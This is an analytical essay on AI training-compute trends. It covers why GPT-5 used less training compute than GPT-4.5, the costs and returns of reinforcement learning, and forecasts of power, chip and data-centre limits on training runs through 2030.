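Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He gave an 80% probability that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave a 60% probability that the largest models would grow by less than a factor of 10 in the three years after that, more slowly than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

He argued that models would get larger again because the causes of the decline were running out. Developers could switch from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's only once. Demand had jumped after GPT-4 and would probably grow more slowly from then on. Some developers had not fully adopted long reasoning and synthetic data, but he thought there were limits to what very small models could do even with excellent training data.

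The lifetime-cost condition supports Erdil's point about demand. The best degree of overtraining depends on S/D, the ratio of tokens served to training tokens. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays constant and the best model gets larger as compute increases. Demand keeps pushing sizes down only if use grows faster than training data. Erdil's argument therefore depends on the future growth of demand, about which he offered a judgment but no data.

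He also expected better chips to favor larger models. Cheaper computation lets customers buy more inference, and he thought a large model would make better use of a big inference budget. A small one might handle long contexts poorly or miss the complex patterns needed to solve hard problems. The Qwen3 results were later consistent with this, though only among models with at most 32 billion parameters.

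Erdil expected slow growth after that because of what customers would pay. He estimated that 2024 hardware could already serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters, some 50 times GPT-4's size, at 10 to 20 tokens per second and $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price, a customer might do nearly as well by hiring a person. He guessed that for most budgets, models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would do better by reasoning for longer, though he called this part of his argument speculation.

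## Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the largest model it had offered. Erdil had expected models to start growing again in that half-year. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 but probably trained with less compute. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

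GPT-5 most likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning had become a way to improve a model with far less compute than more pre-training would take, and because OpenAI could develop it faster on a smaller model. Reinforcement learning had this advantage only because developers had used so little of it before, so the advantage could not last long.

### The reception of GPT-4.5

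OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented the model mainly as an advance in pre-training. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, described its scale as the "next order of magnitude", according to The Decoder. GPT-4.5 answered without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Its system card (OpenAI, 2025) described the post-training as a mix of new techniques and methods like those used for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was therefore the clearest public test of what a larger pre-training run could achieve.

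GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test in OpenAI's own results. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored far higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on one of the two programming tests.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
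| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 did best on factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. In three comparisons, OpenAI's testers preferred it to GPT-4o 57% to 63% of the time.

GPT-4.5 was also very expensive, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, or 30 and 15 times the prices of GPT-4o (Willison 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). The original GPT-4 had cost nearly as much, at $60 and $120 for the version with the longest context (Interconnects, *GPT-4.5*). But unlike GPT-4, GPT-4.5 was not far better than the cheaper models available when it came out.

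Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that GPT-4.5's capabilities "already lag competitors", and The Decoder reported that Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it in many areas. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than an even earlier Claude model. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

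Some commentators concluded that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. Marcus, in *Hot take GPT 4.5 is a nothing burger*, took GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 as evidence that pure scaling had reached sharply diminishing returns. TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) linked the result to a shortage of data, quoting a talk in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) blamed cost as well as data.

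### GPT-4.5 against the earlier trend

A larger training run could stop being worthwhile either because it improves the model less than past experience predicts, or because it improves the model as much as predicted but costs more than some other method. The evidence on GPT-4.5 mostly supports the second explanation.

The blogger tmychow tested the first possibility in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so the differences between them should come mainly from compute rather than better methods. Tmychow fitted a curve to the models' benchmark scores and pre-training compute, then extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve. A second calculation, which started from GPT-4's scores and assumed that training methods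 became four times as efficient each year, gave very similar results.

This test has weaknesses. It extrapolates to more than six times the compute of the largest Llama model, and the tenfold increase over GPT-4 is an assumption. OpenAI may also have used better post-training than Meta, which would raise GPT-4.5's scores for reasons unrelated to pre-training. According to The Decoder, Chen said the model matched OpenAI's internal projections. This statement is relevant because only OpenAI could make the comparison directly, but Chen had an obvious interest in saying so.

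Being on trend was also less impressive than it sounds, because if scores rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute, each step takes ten times as much compute as the last. By 2025 customers compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which already benefited from two years of better methods. Interconnects reported no clear jump in measured capabilities and cited polls by Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, in which most people preferred GPT-4o's writing. Benchmarks can't show whether users will value a gain of the predicted size.

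Axios quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, as saying that o1's lead over GPT-4.5 on most problems showed that pre-training "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He added that pre-training was not dead but would be on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

### Conflicting estimates of GPT-4.5's compute

OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's figures for it are inconsistent. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives a "low-precision" figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but in a note to the same essay Epoch AI says it expects the cost to be only slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4.

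Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts the cost of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3 at about $6 million, which gives a rate for comparing these figures. At that rate, the figure in the list corresponds to about $130 million, $200 million buys 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and $500 million buys 2.5 × 10²⁶. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of four. The highest agrees with the assumption of ten times GPT-4's compute, which Interconnects also guessed from five times the parameters and twice the data.

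The rate is approximate, because DeepSeek may have got more compute per dollar than OpenAI. Epoch AI still thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5, though it gives no figure for GPT-5. If the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, the difference could be small.

### How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own training material, whereas pre-training uses text that already exists. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version, which they used to train an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems:

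1. The system selects 48 problems whose answers software can check.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each one, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution per attempt. This gives 768 attempts and up to 11 million tokens.
3. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The system compares each reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
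5. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. The updated model then starts on new problems.

The longest run on this model repeated the cycle 7,400 times. Over many rounds, the model comes to use the kinds of reasoning that tend to produce correct answers, such as checking its work or trying another approach.

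The method gets little information from each token. Pre-training checks every prediction against the actual next token, while this method gives one mark, right or wrong, for an attempt that may be 14,000 tokens long. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they need new ones as it improves.

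### Generation speed as a training cost

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts it learns from, which adds inference to the compute used for training. Each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and another 6 to learn from, for a total of 8, compared with 6 in pre-training. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, has 37 billion active parameters, and Erdil estimated that it generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 6 × 10²³ that Epoch AI cites from him.

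Generation accounts for a quarter of these operations but a much larger share of the chips' time. By Erdil's figures, generating text is a third to a fifth as efficient as reading a prompt. If learning is as efficient as reading a prompt, generation takes 50% to 63% of the chips' time. Khatri and colleagues assigned separate groups of chips to generation and learning. They also let the generating chips continue while the others updated the model, which left less hardware idle and made training much more efficient.

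More chips allow more attempts at once, but they can't shorten a single attempt by much, because the model has to write its tokens in order. At the speeds Erdil calculated, an attempt of 14,336 tokens takes about 3 minutes with Llama 3 70B and 7 minutes with Llama 3.1 405B. If each of 7,400 rounds had to wait for attempts of that length, the waits would total 15 days with the smaller model and 35 days with the larger one. Overlapping generation and learning reduces the delay, but every experiment still takes longer with a large model.

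Small models were already cheaper to serve to customers, and reinforcement learning made inference part of training too. A small model allows more attempts, updates and experiments on the same number of chips. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats model size, the number and length of attempts, and the number of updates as parts of one decision about how to divide a fixed amount of compute.

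However, larger models can learn more from each unit of reinforcement learning compute. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. That comparison excludes the compute used to pre-train both models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and also found that larger ones generally did better with the same compute. The advantage shrank among the largest models, where the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps. The case for small models therefore rests on speed and the cost of experiments, which matter most while a method is new.

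### Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5

In September 2025, Epoch AI gave roughly this explanation for why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training adds $4 million, while tripling pre-training adds $400 million.

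The methods also let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer can cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million by making better use of the same $2 million of post-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

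The 1% starting point is also approximate, as the few reasoning models with published details show.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Erdil's estimate) | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |

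The figures for R1-Zero come from DeepSeek, as reported by Khatri and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI. R1-Zero is a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without first showing it examples of reasoning. At 30% utilization, its 100,000 GPU-hours amount to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, far below Erdil's estimate for R1. Although the two models differ, this gap in compute suggests that 20% is too high. The Microsoft and Nvidia figures are probably too low to represent leading models, because both companies also trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models.

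Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself should have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too much time and too much compute for experiments. Developers have to write or collect suitable problems, then test many combinations of problems, rewards and settings, and each test is slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt to build GPT-5.

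OpenAI also lacked the spare chips to train GPT-5 with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, as the old pattern would have required. Such a run would take on the order of 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that the run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. It would have occupied about half of the company's GPUs for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

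OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller model to lower inference costs. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could instead have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheaper one.

Epoch AI inferred this explanation from outside OpenAI, which has not confirmed it. McGrew's remark about the best use of compute in 2025 supports the central claim, that reasoning offered better returns. The claim that time and experiments kept OpenAI from using GPT-4.5 is harder to check. It fits what is known about generation speed, but OpenAI might have made the same choice if it had found GPT-4.5 disappointing for other reasons.

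### Why the saving was temporary

Expanding post-training adds little to total compute only while post-training is a small part of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning compute tenfold every four months. If reasoning compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute, and pre-training stays at 100 units, the totals grow as follows:

| Months | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Increase in total over previous row |
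|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute adds 9% to total training compute. After eight months, post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, and the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, post-training compute can't grow much faster than the total training budget.

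The starting share has little effect on the date of parity. The time to parity is 4 × log₁₀(pre-training ÷ post-training) months, which gives just under six months from R1-Zero's 3.75% and 12 months from a share of 0.1%. The growth rate matters more. If post-training compute grew tenfold every eight months instead of every four, parity would take 16 months from a share of 1%, instead of eight.

The evidence for the growth rate is thin and comes mainly from a chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3. In the chart, o3, which was released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI interprets the axis as reasoning compute alone, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be implausible for total compute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on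 reasoning training and was working to raise that to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars.

### Ord's objection: poor returns

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford also thinks the phase when improvements took little compute is ending, but he is less optimistic about what comes next. His October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show AIME scores as compute rises about a hundredfold. The score rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute.

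The second line is about half as steep as the first. Because the axes are logarithmic, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Matching the effect of 100 times as much inference therefore takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The o3 chart showed a similar result, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

In Ord's comparison of later models, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score on several benchmarks, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. His rule predicts this ratio when reinforcement learning compute increases tenfold. OpenAI disclosed the tenfold increase for o3, but Ord inferred the one for GPT-5 from the scores, so the second comparison isn't independent evidence for the rule.

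To compare with pre-training, he used estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute, one full GPT generation, improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. His rule equates that to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He estimated that developers had already achieved roughly such an increase from a tiny starting point while at most doubling the total cost of training, but another millionfold increase is infeasible.

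If more reinforcement learning improves models so little once it already uses a lot of compute, developers have less reason to keep enlarging their runs. Ord expects them to rely on longer reasoning at inference, which adds compute to every use rather than to training. The preprint version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* concludes that most future gains from this kind of scaling will require more reasoning tokens.

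Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument. For tasks that a model can already solve with enough effort, more inference often seems to be a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. But the slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and better algorithms can change them. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of an older, widely used one. If a new method doubled the slope on Ord's chart, reinforcement learning would need a 100-fold increase in compute, the same as inference, instead of a 10,000-fold one. The experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, however, so they show that such a change is possible but not whether OpenAI has achieved it.

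Epoch AI also expects the inference burden to shrink. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that, across tasks, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

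### What controlled studies found

The experiments by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and provide better evidence than published marketing charts. The researchers found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the upper limit that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

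A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run correctly predicted performance up to 100,000. Developers can therefore forecast a long run from its first half, much as they can use scaling laws to forecast pre-training. The ceiling on performance depended on the training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of one baseline method from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised the ceiling, but many other popular techniques only helped the model reach it sooner.

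The curve also shows how quickly a single run approaches its maximum gain. In one of the paper's comparisons, the best method had a B of about 2. With that value, a run achieves half of its possible gain at C_mid, 90% at three times that compute and 99% at ten times. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a developer that wants to use much more compute productively needs harder problems, a better method or a stronger starting model. OpenAI's charts show no ceiling over four orders of magnitude, although Ord suspects they capture only the middle of an S-curve.

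A stronger starting model usually requires more pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how pre-training affects the results of reinforcement learning. They pre-trained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where software can verify every move. Models with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more data also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

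From these results, Shen and colleagues calculated how best to divide a fixed compute budget. As the budget rose, the best share for reinforcement learning increased from about 20% to 28%, and most of the rest went to pre-training. By this calculation, a developer that uses half of its compute for each stage would do better to put more into pre-training. But the largest budget they considered was 10²¹ FLOP, about 20,000 times less than GPT-4's, so the percentages may not apply to leading models.

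*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, a theoretical study from November 2026, also assigns the largest share of compute to pre-training. In its model, however, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. The two studies differ on whether that share rises or falls at large scale, but neither supports increasing reinforcement learning indefinitely on a fixed pre-trained model.

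Other work suggests that the returns are uneven. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found predictable rules for allocating compute to attempts, but they depend on the starting model and the mix of problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 math problems. Both got better at math, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer that wants a generally capable model may therefore need to train on many kinds of problems, each of which adds to the cost of training.

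### The largest models and the best models

From 2023 to 2025, the models trained with the most compute were often not the ones that performed best. The clearest example is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with much more compute than its competitors.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Epoch AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Low-precision |
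| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | High-precision |

Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 22 times as much training compute. That is growth of 5.0 times a year, which matches the long-term trend for the largest runs. But Epoch AI found that most of the leading models by performance, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even two and a half years after its release. That is growth of less than 1.6 times a year. Claims in 2025 that "frontier" compute was still growing fivefold a year and that it had nearly stopped growing could therefore both be right, because "frontier" can mean either the largest training runs or the best-performing models.

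xAI used even more compute for Grok 4, released in July 2025. It trained the model in a data center with 200,000 GPUs, and Ord reads a chart from the launch as showing that reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. If so, xAI had reached parity before its competitors. Yet according to Transformer, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Estimates of its total compute range from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, though Transformer considers the upper figure dubious.

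Grok 4 seems to support Ord's view that reinforcement learning adds little once it already uses a lot of compute. But the comparison is between companies with different data, methods and experience, so it can't isolate the effect of compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result because spending money is easier than improving algorithms. If he is right, a competitor with better methods would have gained more from the same compute.

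### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, a forecast that OpenAI's 2026 models would test. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, a developer can no longer get large gains by expanding a small part of the run, so it has to enlarge the whole run or accept slower progress. OpenAI also had room to increase training compute rapidly, because it was adding chips quickly and its training runs had grown more slowly than its supply of compute.

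Customers' costs also favor larger models, according to tmychow. Long reasoning is expensive to serve, and a larger model may need fewer tokens to reach an answer. If a model costs five times as much per token but needs only a tenth of the tokens, each answer costs half as much. More pre-training also improves a model in many areas at once, whereas reinforcement learning may have to cover them one by one.

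Epoch AI was unsure of its forecast because developers might run short of high-quality text for pre-training or suitable tasks for reinforcement learning. It had raised the possible shortage of tasks earlier, adding that nobody knew how well reasoning training would carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check than in math and programming. Counting compute is also becoming harder. If a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include the compute used to train the large one. Interconnects suspected that OpenAI was already using GPT-4.5 this way. If so, GPT-5 could have used less compute in its own final run while still depending on the compute used to train GPT-4.5.

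Even if growth resumed, Epoch AI thought it might not last long. According to Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, because companies first had to build large enough data centers.

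## Forecasts of the physical limits on training runs

To train with more compute, a developer needs more chips, more electricity and more data, and the chips have to exchange results fast enough to work as one machine. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of these would allow by 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

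So far, companies have added power and chips at least as fast as Epoch AI assumed. In late 2026, the nearest limit appears to be the time it takes to build data centers with enough power. In about 2027, training runs will probably also become so long that extending them further isn't worthwhile.

### The 2030 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* started from the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they grew fourfold a year for six more years, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For power and chips, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share one company could put into a single run, and the compute this would provide over two to nine months. It left open whether any company would pay for such a run.

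| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A training run needs all of its inputs at once, so the scarcest one sets the limit. Epoch AI expected power to be the scarcest, followed by chips.

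### Power

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s. Each accounts for up to 1,700 watts, including networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

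US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, that would reach about 90 GW in 2030, with about 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run could use 8 GW, spread over several sites.

A more pessimistic argument in 2024 was that growth would slow right after GPT-5. GPT-4's chips had drawn about 15 to 25 MW, and the largest data centers drew about 150 MW. If GPT-5 used ten times as many chips as GPT-4, another tenfold increase would require 1 to 2.5 GW, and no data center of that size existed. If the new sites took four years to build, the number of chips in a run could only multiply by about 1.8 each year in the meantime.

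Both forecasts treated power as the main obstacle. They differed on how quickly companies could build gigawatt sites and whether a run had to stay in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November 2026, gives these estimates:

| Data center | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
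| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

IT power covers only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overhead typically add 20% to 40%. About 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

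New Carlisle has already reached the lower end of the range that Epoch AI forecast for a single campus in 2030. Companies built the new sites that the pessimists correctly said would be needed, but did so in less than four years. These sites are concentrated in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

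Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips need less electricity for the same work. Colossus 1, xAI's earlier data center, used about 1,200 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent in mid-2025. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, uses about 630 watts for each, and Hyperion, with a planned 3.7 million, would use about 440. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled every ten months.

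Electricity is still hard to get. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that requests to connect loads of 200 MW or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Companies avoid the wait by generating their own power, often with gas turbines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites Stargate and Hyperion as examples and says that gas plants are relatively cheap and quick to build. But a site that needs several gigawatts of gas power also needs a large pipeline.

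US grids have more spare capacity when demand is not at its peak. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the grids could supply another 76 GW to data centers that agreed to reduce their power use for 22 hours a year. This capacity is spread across many places, so it would be most useful to developers who can train across several sites.

### Construction times

Epoch AI currently estimates that a 1 GW data center takes about 2.1 years to build, counting from the first visible land clearing or construction until the whole facility, including cooling, can draw 1 GW. It measures build times from satellite images, permits and company statements. The individual projects in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* range from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections for unfinished sites.

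The shortest projected time was xAI's own, which had Colossus 2 reaching 1 GW within 12 months, in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's later data, the site had about half of its mid-2026 capacity in April and 946 MW of IT power in mid-June, so reaching 1 GW probably took 13 to 16 months. That is longer than planned but still much shorter than the average.

Larger projects tend to take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait as its investment in compute grows and new bottlenecks appear:

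| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

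On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. If investors wait to see the returns from one stage before they fund the next, longer lead times slow the whole sequence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year and would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but that the longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

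The delay applies to a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share of that compute.

Hyperion is an early test of the lead-time essay, which predicted it for late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Epoch AI now expects it in January 2028, about three years after the start. Lead times at this scale may be growing more slowly than the essay suggested, though its rule of a year per tenfold increase was always rough. The new date could slip, because Epoch AI's June 2026 Hyperion timeline shows no computing capacity before December 2026. Nobody has yet tested the last row of the table, where developers would have to wait for new chip factories.

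Workers may become scarce too. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the workforce at the planned 1.2 GW Abilene site at over 5,000 and calculates that, at that rate, building 100 GW would take 417,000 people. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so there are enough workers in principle, but specialists could be hard to find.

### Training across several sites

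A developer that can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run between several sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The sites then combine their results and update all the copies before the next batch begins. This works well if combining the results takes much less time than processing the batch.

Epoch AI worked through an example with 10 GW spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Over about 100 days, the sites could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP:

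1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run takes about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the results takes longer, and with very fast links the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.
4. Even if no processing happens during the exchange, the run takes less than 5% longer.

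The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. But the result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from smaller experiments, and the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million tokens. With batches of 63 million, the sites would have to update the model every 0.27 seconds. A 220-millisecond exchange would then add about 80% to the training time unless it overlapped with processing.

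Companies have already split training between data centers on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described clusters that span several campuses as uncommon, and nobody had publicly shown one at the scale of the largest runs. A single large campus is simpler and more reliable, so Epoch AI expects companies to expand their campuses as far as they can before linking distant ones.

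Some projects train models on computers with many different owners, connected over the public internet, which is far slower than dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading developers this decade.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. That is about 13 times the capacity of Colossus 2, and about as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025. Total chip production has to be several times larger than the biggest run requires, because several developers compete for the chips and also use them to serve customers.

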